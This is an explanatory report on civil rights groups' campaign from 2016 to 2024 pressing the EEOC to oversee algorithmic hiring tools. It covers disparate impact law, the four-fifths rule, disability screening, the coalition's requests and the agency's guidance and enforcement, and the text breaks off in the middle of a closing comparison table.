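# How civil rights groups pressed the EEOC on AI hiring tools

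## Who were the groups, and why did they turn to the EEOC?

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) is the US federal agency that enforces the laws against job discrimination. The two most relevant laws are Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans discrimination by race, color, religion, sex or national origin, and the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 (ADA), which bans disability discrimination and requires employers to make reasonable accommodation. From 2018, American civil rights, disability rights and technology policy organisations pressed the EEOC to act on software that screens job applicants. The agency launched an initiative on artificial intelligence in October 2021, almost three years after the first major report behind the campaign.

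In an April 2021 statement, the Center for Democracy & Technology (2021) listed résumé screeners, gamified assessments, automated video interviews and personality tests as examples of such software, and said that 33 percent of businesses used AI-powered hiring tools. Employers mostly get these tools from vendors, the companies that build or sell them. In *Help Wanted*, Rieke and Bogen (2018) observed that the tools rarely decide whom to hire but "often automate rejections", many of them early in the hiring process.

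Five organisations appear repeatedly in the campaign, though the signatories differ between documents. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights is an alliance of more than 200 national organisations. Upturn, a small Washington nonprofit that studies how technology affects equity and justice, did much of the research. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) is a nonprofit that worked on digital privacy and free expression before it took up hiring. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had lawyers working on both privacy and discrimination. The American Association of People with Disabilities is a national advocacy group for disabled Americans.

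### A system that waits for complaints

An EEOC case normally starts with a charge, a formal complaint from a worker or applicant who suspects discrimination. The agency has broad power to subpoena evidence, but only after it receives a charge, as Rieke, Janardan and colleagues explain in *Essential Work*, Upturn's 2021 study of online job applications. If investigators find a violation, the agency usually tries to settle the matter confidentially, and it can go to court.

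All this depends on applicants knowing enough to complain. Kyle Behm, an engineering student diagnosed with bipolar disorder, applied for an hourly job at the supermarket chain Kroger and took a personality test. The test scored him "red" and Kroger turned him down. Jenny Yang, a former chair of the EEOC, told his story to a House subcommittee in February 2020. According to the hearing record, the House Committee on Education and Labor's *The Future of Work* (2021), Behm learned why he was rejected only because a friend worked at the company. His father filed charges against Kroger and several other employers in 2012, and the EEOC took no public action. The lack of public action is hard to interpret because Title VII forbids the agency to publish charges or anything said or done in settlement talks.

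The EEOC can open an investigation without a complainant if one of its commissioners files a Commissioner charge. But Rieke and colleagues found that, in practice, these charges usually grow out of individual complaints. For instance, while looking into complaints about attendance rules at some Verizon affiliates, EEOC investigators discovered that every affiliate had the same rules and widened the case. If a screening tool draws no complaints, investigators don't have that starting point.

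The Labor Department's Office of Federal Contract Compliance Programs (OFCCP), by contrast, audits several thousand federal contractors a year whether or not anyone has complained. But it covers only contractors, and the first stage of its audits examines overall hiring figures for each group of jobs, not the software used in hiring. For most private employers, the EEOC was the agency with the relevant powers, so the groups put much of their effort into getting it to use them without waiting for complaints.

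### Disparate impact and the four-fifths rule

The Center for Democracy & Technology conceded in *Big data and employment* (2016), a letter to the EEOC, that few companies would openly use race, sex or age as a criterion. But an algorithm can still sort people along those lines through proxies such as credit history. The legal doctrine for this problem is disparate impact, which treats a neutral practice as discrimination if it disproportionately excludes a protected group and the needs of the job do not justify it. The Supreme Court recognised the doctrine in 1971 in *Griggs v. Duke Power Company*. The company had required a high school diploma and two aptitude tests for its better jobs. These requirements kept out Black workers at a much higher rate and had no relation to the work. Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991.

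A case has three steps, which the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *The Origins of Disparate Impact and How it Works* sets out with the burden of proof at each:

1. The applicant shows, with statistics, that the practice excludes a protected group disproportionately.
2. The employer must then prove that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
3. Even if the employer succeeds, the applicant can win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would serve the employer's legitimate purpose.

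Software makes each step harder for the applicant. Rieke and Bogen pointed out that many people do not realise a predictive tool has been used to assess them. Those who do may be unable to pay for expert witnesses or get the access they need to describe the tool's effects, "let alone propose a less discriminatory alternative".

Federal agencies use a rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, to judge the disproportion in step one. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures of 1978, which set out how employers should check hiring tests for adverse impact and for validity, meaning evidence that a test measures something relevant to the job. Under the rule, agencies will generally not act if a protected group's selection rate is at least 80 percent of the rate for the most successful group. If a tool passes 60 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, the ratio is 0.42 ÷ 0.60 = 0.70,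 which is below the threshold of 0.80. At least 48 women would have to pass for the tool to meet the threshold.

A ratio of 0.70 is a reason to investigate. It does not prove that the employer intended to exclude women, or even that the tool is unlawful, because the employer may still show that it is job-related. The ratio also does not account for sample size. Courts typically look for a disparity with less than a 5 percent probability of arising by chance. With 100 men and 100 women, that probability is about 1 percent under a standard test. With 50 of each and the same pass rates (30 men and 21 women pass), the ratio is still 0.70 but the probability rises to about 7 percent.

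A ratio above 0.80 does not prove that a tool is free of disparate impact either. If 6,000 of 10,000 men and 5,400 of 10,000 women pass, the ratio is 0.90, but a gap that large would almost never arise by chance. Courts have therefore declined to define disparate impact by the four-fifths threshold or any other fixed figure.

The Guidelines contain another gap, the "bottom line" standard. Agencies do not expect an employer to examine each component of its hiring process if the whole process shows no adverse impact. Suppose the employer in the example interviews the 60 men and 42 women who passed and hires ten of each. Because it hired equal numbers, the employer has little reason to examine the tool that turned away 58 women.

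People already disagreed about whether the Guidelines could handle machine learning. Esther Lander, a lawyer who advised employers, told the House subcommittee that she had no difficulty applying them to AI tools. She argued that if a tool had learned to favour a particular zip code, the employer could not show competent test design, however well the zip code predicted success, and that a proper validation study has to explain what the tool measures. Rieke and Bogen were unpersuaded, because much validation relies on correlation with job performance. If supervisors' ratings are biased, a model that accurately predicts those ratings will reproduce the bias.

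Lander's reading of the text may well be right, but it does not solve the practical problem. Agencies ask for validity evidence only once they are investigating an employer for disparate impact, and an investigation normally requires a charge.

### What the researchers could see

*Help Wanted*, which Upturn published in December 2018, surveyed products used at each stage of hiring, from the job advertisement to the final offer. Upturn attended industry conferences, studied the features and interfaces of leading tools, and read vendors' marketing and technical documents. The report concluded that bias would arise in predictive tools "by default" unless somebody took active steps against it, and that deleting race or sex from the data would not be enough. One résumé-screening company had found that its model treated the name Jared and a history of high school lacrosse as strong signs of success.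 An employer had found that distance from work was the best predictor of how long people stayed, and that it correlated strongly with race.

The report also took seriously the vendors' claim that software could reduce the prejudice of individual recruiters, since human recruiters had a poor record on bias. It could not identify which employers used which tools, and it presented the products it examined as examples of general types. It therefore provides good evidence of how bias can enter hiring, but only weak evidence of how often this happens.

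For *Essential Work*, published in May 2021, Rieke and colleagues studied the same systems by applying for jobs. Between late January 2020 and March 2021, they submitted one application to each of 15 very large employers of hourly workers, including Walmart, Amazon and Starbucks, for entry-level jobs around Washington. They used an author's real name and a generic résumé, recorded every step and captured the web traffic. They also interviewed experts and read vendors' papers.

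Five of the 15 employers gave personality tests. CVS asked applicants to choose between "It is important to question authority" and a statement that they always do what a manager tells them. The authors thought many such questions had little to do with stocking shelves or running a till, and suspected that some might help employers avoid hiring union sympathisers. Only Walmart disclosed a test result. It told the applicant that they had failed, but not which test. Three employers gave information about disability accommodations just before their assessments, but none of them explained what the assessment would involve.

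The researchers could not see what employers did with the answers or how they scored, ranked or rejected applicants. Even if they had, a single application per company could not have revealed a difference between groups. Their first finding was that nobody can fully assess an employer's digital hiring from outside.

Lander had told Congress that few people had sued over AI tools and that no published study showed them to be more discriminatory than paper tests. Upturn's work gave a reason why both lawsuits and studies would be scarce even if the tools discriminated widely, though it did not refute her. It pointed to an investigator with the power to demand records as the remedy.

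### Why an audit can miss disabled applicants

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) took up disability in December 2020 with the policy paper *Algorithm-driven Hiring Tools: Innovative Recruitment or Expedited Disability Discrimination?* The group was concerned about tests that measure a disability instead of an ability. Its president, Alexandra Reeve Givens, had argued that statistical audits generally work badly for detecting disability discrimination because disabilities take so many forms.

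In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 applicants, 100 are disabled, and four of those have a speech impediment that an automated video interview cannot handle. The tool rejects all four and passes half of everyone else. It therefore passes 48 of the 100 disabled applicants (48%) and 450 of the 900 others (50%), a ratio of 0.96. The audit finds no problem, even though the tool rejects everyone with that impediment.

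Under the ADA, those four rejections may be unlawful regardless of the average. The think tank Brookings, in *The EEOC wants to make AI hiring fairer for people with disabilities*, also concluded from later EEOC guidance that group statistics can look fair while an individual suffers illegal discrimination. Real audits would also be harder because disclosing a disability is voluntary and only six of Upturn's 15 employers asked about it. The Uniform Guidelines do not cover disability.

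Accommodation is the usual remedy under the ADA, but applicants have to know they need it. CDT therefore wanted employers to explain how a tool works before the test begins, and thought it would be even better to design tests accessible to everyone.

### From separate letters to a coalition

Some of the groups had worked together before they took up hiring software. In February 2014 the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights and many allies, including the ACLU, released the Civil Rights Principles for the Era of Big Data, which called for fairness in automated decisions. The Leadership Conference's *EEOC Big Data Comments* (2016) notes that the White House cited the principles in its review of big data.

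The EEOC held a public meeting on big data in employment on October 13, 2016. According to the EEOC, the speakers were industrial psychologists, lawyers and economists. Lotito, Schuman and Jackson, writing for a law firm that represents employers, reported in *Littler's Marko Mrkonich Testifies at EEOC Meeting on Implications of Big Data* that the speakers all agreed employers were already using such data and would use more of it.

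Within three weeks, CDT, the ACLU and the Leadership Conference had each written to the EEOC with different requests. CDT asked the agency to issue guidelines on designing and testing hiring algorithms, and to audit the systems itself. The ACLU (2016) asked for policy guidance on targeted job advertisements, which some people never see, and on employers' use of health data to identify pregnant employees. The Leadership Conference encouraged the agency to take "appropriate steps" against flawed data and discriminatory uses.

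The EEOC issued no report or guidance after the meeting. Yang, who chaired the agency at the time, later told Congress that it had set up a task force but had no staff with the technical knowledge to evaluate these systems. Her term as chair ended in January 2017.

Three years after that meeting, in October 2019, the Urban Institute hosted about 50 people to discuss fairness in hiring algorithms. Yang had joined the Washington research organisation that spring. Its partners for the event were Upturn, the Leadership Conference and the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law. In *Ensuring a Future That Advances Equity in Algorithmic Employment Decisions*, Yang (2020) wrote that the participants included data scientists, software developers, psychologists, employment lawyers and employers. Civil rights organisations then began to draft shared principles, which they published later in 2020.

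While that drafting was under way, Upturn and the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights took their case to Congress. Their joint *Letter for the Record* (2020), dated February 3, went to the leaders of the House subcommittee two days before Yang testified. The groups recommended that hiring technology not discriminate, that it judge people on their ability to do the job, that applicants receive notice and explanations, and that employers and vendors be more open and submit to public audits by third parties. Their fifth recommendation was to give the EEOC the means for "proactive oversight", because applicants could not be expected to start complaints on their own. The subcommittee's chair, Suzanne Bonamici, entered the letter and *Help Wanted* into the record.

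The people involved knew one another well. Natasha Duarte, who had signed CDT's 2016 letter, co-wrote *Essential Work* at Upturn. Both Upturn reports thank Yang for her help, and the second also thanks staff of the Leadership Conference and CDT. Yang went on to direct the OFCCP. *Urging the Biden Administration to Address Technology's Role in Hiring Discrimination*, by Yu, Rieke and Duarte, published the coalition's memo, whose recipients included Yang and the EEOC's new chair, Charlotte Burrows. These ties show that the groups had access to senior officials, but not that they changed an official's mind.

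## What did the groups ask for?

On July 29, 2020, civil rights organisations published the shared principles they had begun drafting after the October 2019 meeting. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Civil Rights Principles for Hiring Assessment Technologies* has 26 signatories, including the ACLU, CDT, Upturn and the NAACP. It defines a hiring assessment technology as any assessment that relies wholly or partly on technology, such as algorithms or statistical models, to help evaluate job applicants. The definition covers online multiple-choice tests and video interviews scored by software. The groups wanted rules for these tools and did not ask for a ban on any of them. The Leadership Conference titled its announcement *Civil Rights Groups Call for Strong Guardrails in Hiring Assessment Technologies* (2020).

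There are five principles:

1. Nondiscrimination: organisations should test their models for discriminatory patterns, since removing demographic data does not remove proxies for it. The groups singled out facial and voice analysis, which they said was inaccurate for people of color, people with non-native accents, and transgender and nonbinary people.
2. Job-relatedness: an assessment should measure skills that matter to the job. Before using it, an organisation should be able to describe what it measures and show that it really does so.
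3. Notice and explanation: applicants should learn how a tool will assess them in time to request an accommodation, and should get feedback afterwards. The groups pointed out that federal law already entitles consumers to standardised reasons when a lender turns them down.
4. Auditing: organisations should audit their tools before and after deployment, preferably through independent third parties, and publish the methods and results. A vendor's own tests are not enough, because a model can behave differently on an employer's actual applicants.
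5. Oversight and accountability: regulators should have the mandate, resources and expertise to investigate without waiting for complaints, including the ability to request information about how organisations develop and use the tools.

The signatories addressed organisations, regulators and policymakers in general, without naming the EEOC. Upturn and the Leadership Conference had named it five months earlier in their letter to the House Committee on Education and Labor. The signatories' requests to government were also cautious. They said policymakers should "begin to consider" new regulations and guidance, and agencies should at least publish research, including a candid account of their own capacity to oversee these tools.

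### Ten senators question the EEOC

Ten Democratic senators, led by Michael Bennet of Colorado, wrote to the EEOC's chair, Janet Dhillon, on December 8, 2020. They expected employers to rely more on screening software when rehiring during the pandemic. They asked whether the EEOC had ever investigated such tools or taken enforcement action over them, and what had followed from its 2016 meeting on big data. Section 705(g)(5) of Title VII allows the EEOC to carry out and publish technical studies. The senators asked whether the agency could use this power to request assessment tools, algorithms and applicant data and test them for disparate impact, even if no one had filed a discrimination charge.

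The senators had clearly read the coalition's work, since they cited *Help Wanted* in three footnotes. They also wrote that hiring processes should "advance equity in hiring, rather than erect artificial and discriminatory barriers", which closely resembles the line in the Principles that hiring tools "must advance equity, not erect artificial barriers to employment". The phrase about artificial barriers goes back to the *Griggs* decision, but the contrast with equity does not, so whoever drafted the letter had probably seen the Principles. However, nothing in the letter shows that the coalition requested it or helped to write it, and the Office of Senator Michael Bennet credited no outside group in its press release, *Bennet, Colleagues Call on EEOC to Clarify Authority to Investigate Bias* (2020).

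The EEOC replied on January 15, 2021, five days before the change of administration. An official writing for Dhillon said that, to the agency's knowledge, it had received no charge over the use of new hiring technologies. It had brought no enforcement proceedings over them and issued no specific guidance. The official added that the basic legal requirements generally applied to new and older tools in the same way.

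The statement about charges is hard to reconcile with other evidence. Yang had told Congress about a Bloomberg report that the EEOC had at least two investigations into charges of algorithmic discrimination in recruitment, and Kyle Behm's father had filed charges over personality tests in 2012. The senators had asked about tools that screen people after they apply, so charges about job advertisements may have fallen outside the question. The EEOC also may not have considered personality tests new.

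On technical studies, the official raised four objections:

1. Employers were unlikely to share their data voluntarily, because it might expose them to a charge or a lawsuit.
2. The EEOC could not compel them, since courts enforce its subpoenas only when they have a plausible connection to a charge.
3. The tools might be trade secrets, and federal law restricts what agencies can publish about those.
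4. The results might not generalise. Many tools compare applicants with a profile of the employer's own high performers, so the "same" product could disadvantage women at one company and not at another.

The senators had asked what further authority and resources the EEOC would need. The official answered only that some studies might be feasible, but that the agency could not say whether it had the authority or resources for them without knowing what they would involve.

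### The memo of July 2021

Six months later, eight groups sent the EEOC's new chair, Charlotte Burrows, a much more specific list of requests. Their July 13 memo, which the ACLU published as *Addressing Technology's Role in Hiring Discrimination* (2021), also went to the labor secretary, the head of the Justice Department's civil rights division and Yang at the OFCCP. According to Yu and colleagues, the groups sent the administration two companion memos, one on housing and one on financial services.

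The groups first asked the EEOC to use its power to conduct technical studies, which it had never used to gather information about employers' adoption of hiring technologies. They suggested it work with large employers or vendors where appropriate. They also asked it to consider Commissioner charges and the directed investigations available under the laws on age discrimination and equal pay. To show the need for this, they wrote that the EEOC "had not acted upon a single complaint" about new hiring technologies. The wording is slightly unfair, since the agency had said it knew of no such complaints.

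The groups also wanted the EEOC and the Labor and Justice departments to begin formally revising the Uniform Guidelines to cover recruitment and disability, set standards for audits that do not rely on statistics, and put more weight on job-relatedness. In the meantime, the EEOC could update its published questions and answers to stress the Guidelines' limits, and issue informal guidance encouraging vendors and employers to design, test and audit their tools to prevent discrimination. Employers would then know what information to seek from a vendor before buying a tool.

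The groups wanted a wider definition of "applicant," which determines whom an employer has to count. Under the OFCCP's Internet Applicant Rule, a person becomes an applicant by expressing interest in a job and indicating that they have the basic qualifications. Someone whose online profile a recruiter's software scans and passes over may not count, and someone who gives up partway through an application does not. Suppose 100 blind people start an online application, 40 abandon it because their screen readers cannot handle a game, and 30 of the remaining 60 pass. The employer can report a pass rate of 50 percent, although only 30 percent of those who started passed. The groups wanted the OFCCP to count everyone whom software screens, including people who drop out because a process is inaccessible, and they wanted the EEOC and other agencies to adopt the same rule.

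Disability was much more prominent in the memo than in the Principles. The groups asked the EEOC to make employers record which accommodations they offered, which ones applicants requested, which requests they denied, and how many people they rejected in each situation. The agency would collect these records periodically. The groups also asked it to consider adding disability status to the EEO-1, the form on which larger employers report the makeup of their workforce. Only one of the 26 signatories in 2020 was a disability organisation, compared with two of the eight in 2021.

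Finally, the groups asked for workshops where agencies would gather evidence from employers, researchers, advocates and affected communities, and share what they learned with the public. The EEOC had not shared what it learned with the public after its 2016 meeting.

### How far the memo answered the EEOC

The groups twice cited the EEOC's reply to the senators but did not respond to its objections one by one. Their best answer was on subpoenas, because a Commissioner charge gives the EEOC a legal basis for a subpoena that it lacks when it carries out a study. But charges stay confidential, so an investigation could find discrimination at one company and still leave the public knowing little about the industry.

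The proposal was also somewhat circular. The groups wanted Commissioner charges "when supported by its research and information gathering", but the EEOC could not compel employers to supply material for the research. Rieke and colleagues had acknowledged two months earlier that Congress might eventually need to give the agency new powers, but the memo contained no such request. It did offer a way around the problem through the Labor Department, where the OFCCP could require federal contractors to list their selection procedures in routine audits and could publish more of what it found.

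The groups proposed voluntary joint studies but offered employers no protection from liability, which the EEOC expected to deter them. Some companies might have agreed anyway, since the vendor pymetrics, which makes game-based assessments, had already gone through a third-party audit in 2020. But a study limited to volunteers would probably examine the most careful companies. The groups did not address trade secrets, beyond asking the OFCCP to publish what the law permitted.

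The groups did not answer the point about generalising either, although they could have. They wanted information about the adoption and design of hiring tools as well as their impact. The EEOC could find out how many large employers use personality tests, and whether they check them for bias, without assuming that a disparity at one company would recur at another. If a tool's effects vary between employers, each employer has good reason to audit its own version, as the Principles had recommended. But the EEOC had said it could not judge its authority without knowing what a study would entail, and the groups did not give it a study design.

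### When does a correlation justify a test?

The groups saw a risk that employers could use the Uniform Guidelines to defend a test that had a disparate impact by showing only a correlation, even if the trait behind the correlation clearly had nothing to do with the job.

In a hypothetical call centre with 200 employees, those who list skiing as a hobby get better performance ratings, and a model detects this pattern. Of the 40 skiers, 30 (75 percent) have high ratings, compared with 80 of the other 160 (50 percent). Under a standard test, a gap this large would arise by chance only about one time in 200. But skiing does not help anyone handle a phone call. The supervisors may ski too and favour other skiers, or skiers may have more money and less trouble getting to work. If few Black applicants ski and the centre starts to favour skiers, it will turn away Black applicants who would have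 done the job just as well. On the reading that the groups feared, the correlation would be a sufficient defence for the employer.

A rejected applicant could still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative existed, but Rieke and colleagues noted that courts have decided very few cases on this basis. They also described a 2016 case in which a federal appeals court upheld a police promotion test with a large disparate impact on Black and Hispanic candidates. A psychologist had testified that the test was "minimally valid", despite finding about 80 percent of it invalid.

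The Principles had already rejected "mere correlations" as a justification for adverse impact. Esther Lander, the employers' lawyer, said the existing Guidelines require an explanation of what a test measures. If she was right, the call centre would lose under the current rules, and the groups needed better enforcement more than new text. The memo is consistent with her reading, since it referred only to a risk that employers could interpret the Guidelines too loosely.

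Some vendors think this debate overlooks how bad the alternatives are. In 2022, current and former employees of pymetrics argued that AI hiring tools should be compared with the tests employers already use. Black candidates score on average about one standard deviation below white candidates on cognitive ability tests. If an employer sets the pass mark so that half of white candidates pass, only about 16 percent of Black candidates do, a ratio of 0.32. Many industrial psychologists have accepted such gaps as unavoidable in tests that predict performance well. Machine learning lets a vendor build many versions of an assessment and keep one that predicts success with a much smaller gap.

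The pymetrics employees supported this with results from 60 models that the company built for 26 employers and used on about 400,000 candidates. On average, Black candidates passed at 0.93 times the rate of white candidates, Hispanic candidates at 0.97 times that rate, and women at 0.98 times the rate of men. The company supplied the data and had an obvious commercial interest in the result, but the sample was large and made up of real applicants, so the figures are good evidence that a vendor can greatly reduce racial and sex disparities if it tries. They are little evidence about vendors that do not try, and some individual models may have had ratios below 0.80 despite the high averages.

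The results are less helpful on job-relatedness. To check validity, pymetrics trained each model on 80 percent of a sample of successful employees and tested whether it could identify the other 20 percent. A model that passes, as the skiing model might, can recognise people who resemble a company's current high performers, but the check does not show why the resemblance matters.

The groups wanted every tool to be job-related, even if it had no disparate impact. One reason was that a test can misjudge a disabled applicant even when large groups pass at equal rates. The pymetrics analysis found no disadvantage for candidates who used accommodations for colour blindness, dyslexia or ADHD, but it covered only those three conditions.

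### From principles to draft rules

In *Call for Public Comment on Workforce Policies*, sent in April 2021, the Center for Democracy & Technology and four other organisations also asked a Senate committee to support training for jobseekers and employers. Jobseekers would learn how hiring tools might evaluate them, how to ask for accommodations and what to do about suspected discrimination. Companies had begun to sell coaching on how to get a résumé past screening software, and the groups worried about people who could not afford it. They called training a first step and repeated their request for clearer guidance, proactive investigation and enforcement. Training could help applicants request accommodations, but it would not show them how a tool treats other people.

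By 2022, more cities and states were considering rules on hiring technology, and the groups thought many of the proposals were too weak. The Center for Democracy & Technology, the American Association of People with Disabilities, the ACLU, the Leadership Conference, the National Women's Law Center and Upturn spent a year turning the Principles into twelve detailed standards that lawmakers could use. They published the standards that December as *Civil Rights Standards for 21st Century Employment Selection Procedures* (2022).

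Under these standards, an independent auditor would examine a tool before its first use and then at least once a year for each position. The auditor would measure the size of any disparity and test whether it was statistically significant, so that a small or large sample would not make the results misleading. If an audit found adverse impact that the employer could not eliminate, the employer would have to stop using the tool or show that it was the least discriminatory valid method. Under Title VII, the applicant has the burden of showing that a less discriminatory alternative exists.

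The groups asked that applicants be allowed to opt out of an automated assessment and have a person or a non-automated test evaluate them instead. Applicants rejected by a tool would get an explanation and a chance to correct mistakes. Employers and vendors would have to keep the data and code needed for later investigations for five years or for as long as they used the tool, whichever was longer.

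The groups had also changed their position on bans. They now wanted to prohibit tools that analyse, among other things, personality, emotional state, facial movements or tone of voice. Employers would need an enforcement agency's approval before using other automated tools.

The groups would let an employer use a correlation to show validity if it added "theoretical, logical, or causal reasoning" to explain why the trait should predict ability to do the job. In the skiing example, the call centre would have to explain why skiing should predict ability to do its work. The same rule would apply to a paper multiple-choice test with a fixed scoring key, which partly answers the vendors' complaint that critics hold algorithms to a higher standard than older tests.

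Thirteen organisations endorsed the Standards, but only seven of them had signed the Principles in 2020. Five of the six newcomers were disability organisations. The groups that signed only the Principles may not have disagreed with the Standards, but the Standards proposed far more than the Principles had, and much of it would require new legislation. The Standards would also have dealt with the EEOC's doubts about voluntary cooperation by requiring employers to file a detailed summary of every audit with the enforcement agency, which would post it online.

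## What did the EEOC do, and how did the groups judge it?

The EEOC (2021) announced its Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Fairness Initiative on October 28, 2021, three and a half months after the coalition's memo. It had five plans:

1. Set up an internal working group.
2. Hold listening sessions on algorithmic tools with the people they affect and other interested parties.
3. Gather information about the adoption, design and impact of hiring and other employment technologies.
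4. Identify promising practices.
5. Issue technical assistance, meaning staff explanations of existing law that are not binding and need no vote of the Commission.

The listening sessions, information gathering and technical assistance matched requests in the memo. The announcement did not mention the memo's more forceful proposals: Commissioner charges, technical studies under Title VII and a revision of the Uniform Guidelines. The agency did disclose that it had trained its systemic investigators, who handle the cases with the widest effects, extensively on AI that year. Yang had told Congress that the EEOC had no staff able to evaluate these systems, and the training began to fill that gap.

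### Disability came first

On May 12, 2022, the EEOC published its first technical assistance on how the ADA applies to hiring software, along with a short tip sheet for workers. The Justice Department issued guidance the same day. Paretti, Ray and Mrkonich summarised the EEOC document for employers in *EEOC Issues Guidance on Artificial Intelligence and Americans with Disabilities Act Considerations*. The EEOC described three ways employers could break the law: failing to accommodate an applicant, using a tool that screens out a disabled person who could do the job, and asking questions likely to reveal a disability before making an offer.

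Most of the document was about screening out. A visual memory test may measure memory accurately for most people and still screen out someone with a good memory and poor eyesight. A concentration test may give a low score to an applicant with post-traumatic stress disorder who could concentrate at a quiet workstation, which the employer might have to provide. The EEOC warned employers that validating a tool, or checking it for race and sex disparities, might not be enough, because each disability is unique. CDT's president had made much the same argument about audits.

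The agency also encouraged employers to tell applicants what a tool measures, how it measures it, and whether a disability might lower their score. An employer could be liable for a vendor's failure to accommodate an applicant, even if the applicant had told only the vendor about needing accommodation.

Paretti and his colleagues, who represent employers, thought the document raised more questions than it answered. The EEOC warned that a chatbot might break the law by rejecting applicants for employment gaps caused by a disability. But it did not say whether the chatbot could ask applicants to explain a gap, or whether that would be an unlawful question about disability. The criticism is fair, since an employer trying to avoid unlawful rejections could easily end up asking an unlawful question.

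The American Association of People with Disabilities (AAPD) and CDT welcomed the document on the day it appeared. In a joint statement (AAPD, 2022), they called it the first guidance of its kind from a US government agency and said it followed "long-standing calls" from the two groups and others. They wanted the agencies to expand it and back it with enforcement.

### What the Commission heard in January 2023

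The EEOC held a public hearing on January 31, 2023. CWC's *EEOC Hearing Focuses On Risks In Using Artificial Intelligence In Employment Context* (2023) described the 12 witnesses as academics and worker advocates and noted that no AI developers took part. But the witness list in the EEOC's *Meeting of January 31, 2023* (2023) also includes a vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce and a lawyer who represents employers.

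The ACLU and CDT testified, and both treated the disability guidance as a first step. Scherer (2023), in *Confronting the Threat of Employment Discrimination in the Algorithmic Age*, asked the Commission on CDT's behalf to turn one of its promising practices, measuring only abilities that are truly necessary for the job, into a rule it would enforce. He also wanted it to declare that a correlation alone cannot show that a test is job-related. He gave the example of a program that learns which words appear in the résumés of successful marketing specialists. Even with thousands of résumés, it could not reliably detect interpersonal skills, so it would give an incomplete picture of the applicant.

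Two academics supported him. Venkatasubramanian (2023) said in *Testimony of Suresh Venkatasubramanian* that developers should choose data that has been shown to causally affect the outcome. The law professor Pauline Kim, citing the coalition's 2020 Principles, said that employers should not be able to defend a discriminatory tool with statistical correlations alone.

In *Testimony of Gary D. Friedman*, the employers' lawyer thought the Uniform Guidelines already covered AI tools. Quoting them, he said an employer could justify a disparate impact by showing that the tool was "predictive of or significantly correlated with important elements of job performance". This is close to the reading the groups had feared in 2021.

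Friedman agreed with the groups that employers should tell applicants about these tools and audit them, but he wanted employers to have room to experiment and correct their mistakes. He pointed to a Massachusetts law that gives employers a defence against equal pay claims if they have reviewed their own pay in good faith and made reasonable progress on any gaps. *Testimony of Jordan Crenshaw*, given on behalf of the US Chamber, opposed one-size-fits-all requirements such as third-party audits because there were no standards or certification for auditors. The privacy organisation EPIC (2023), which supported the EEOC's focus on technology, also found most audits weak and inconsistent. The groups' 2022 Standards would have dealt with this by specifying what an audit had to cover.

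The witnesses also disagreed about whether the software made hiring fairer. Moore (2023), testifying for the ACLU in *Navigating Employment Discrimination in AI and Automated Systems*, cited a study in which a typical AI tool selected 50 percent fewer Black applicants than human recruiters did. Friedman cited a study of one company's software engineers, in which an algorithm increased the hiring of women and racial minorities, among others. The candidates it picked were also 14 percent more likely than other candidates to pass the interview and get an offer. Both results may be correct, since tools differ in their data and design, but neither shows what most employers' tools do.

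Moore again asked for technical studies to find out. She suggested the agency could publish its findings in summary or aggregated form, which would address at least part of its 2021 objection about trade secrets.

### Title VII and the enforcement plan

In April 2023 the EEOC, the Justice Department and two other agencies pledged to enforce existing law against biased automated systems (Proskauer, *EEOC, FTC, and Other Federal Agencies Release Joint Statement on Confronting Bias*, 2023). On May 18 the EEOC published technical assistance on Title VII.

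Several witnesses in January had urged the EEOC to reject the four-fifths rule, according to Cohen Milstein's *EEOC Starts New Year Targeting AI-Based Discrimination*. The agency kept the rule but warned that it might not accept compliance as proof that a tool was lawful. Courts had already declined to define disparate impact by the rule's 80 percent threshold. *EEOC Guidance Tackles AI and Other Advanced Technologies in Employment Decision Making*, a guide for employers, therefore overstates the change when it describes the warning as a retreat from the rule. The agency's guidance covered how to measure adverse impact, the first step in a disparate impact case. It did not settle when a correlation justifies a test, the question Scherer and Kim had wanted answered.

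The EEOC was also preparing its Strategic Enforcement Plan, a statement of its enforcement priorities. The January 2023 draft listed automated systems that target job advertisements, recruit applicants or help make hiring decisions, as Upturn (2023) noted in a comment on the draft. The ACLU (2023) also submitted a comment, with Moore's testimony attached. The final plan, for fiscal years 2024 to 2028, kept the emphasis on technology. Agency staff and employers could learn from it where the EEOC intended to look, but it gave investigators no new powers.

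### An age limit written into software

In 2022 the EEOC sued iTutorGroup, which taught English online to students in China. The agency alleged that the company had programmed its application software to automatically reject women over 55 and men over 60. The company settled for $365,000 in September 2023, so no court ruled on the allegation.

The groups later correctly described this as the EEOC's first case involving an automated decision system. The alleged system was very simple, and Friedman had pointed out at the hearing that it was not technically AI. It compared an applicant's age with a fixed limit that somebody had chosen. Such a rule is intentional discrimination, so the EEOC did not need to compare pass rates or dispute whether the tool predicted performance.

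The case therefore did not test how the agency would deal with a model that had learned from past data to disfavour a group. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Employment Task Force Priorities for the U.S. Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC)* (2023) pointed out that two federal appeals courts had ruled that job applicants cannot bring disparate impact claims under the age discrimination law. In the areas those courts cover, applicants rejected by a model that had learned to reject older people would have no claim unless they could show intent, even if the model had almost the same effect as iTutorGroup's alleged age limits.

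### What the groups still wanted

The Leadership Conference's letter, dated October 26, 2023, covered eight subjects, including automated systems, pay equity, harassment and the rights of pregnant workers. AI was therefore only one of several priorities, even for the EEOC's allies. The task force praised the technical assistance and the joint statement, and asked for guidance with specific steps for employers. It also wanted workers to be able to opt out of automated assessments without being punished.

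Six groups, including the ACLU, CDT and Upturn, sent a much more detailed assessment on January 25, 2024. In the ACLU's *EEOC priorities on automated systems and technological discrimination* (2024), they praised the agency's "strong and persistent focus" on the subject and made nine requests. Three were for 2024: fact sheets on workers' rights, fuller and more formal guidance for employers, and guidance on when vendors are liable. The other six were for the remaining years of the enforcement plan.

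The table compares the main requests of July 2021 with the position in January 2024.

| Request in 2021 | What the EEOC had done | The six groups' judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Technical studies | Promised to gather information | Asked again, as a longer-term priority |
| Commissioner charges | Made technology an enforcement priority; sued iTutorGroup | Applauded both; asked again for charges |
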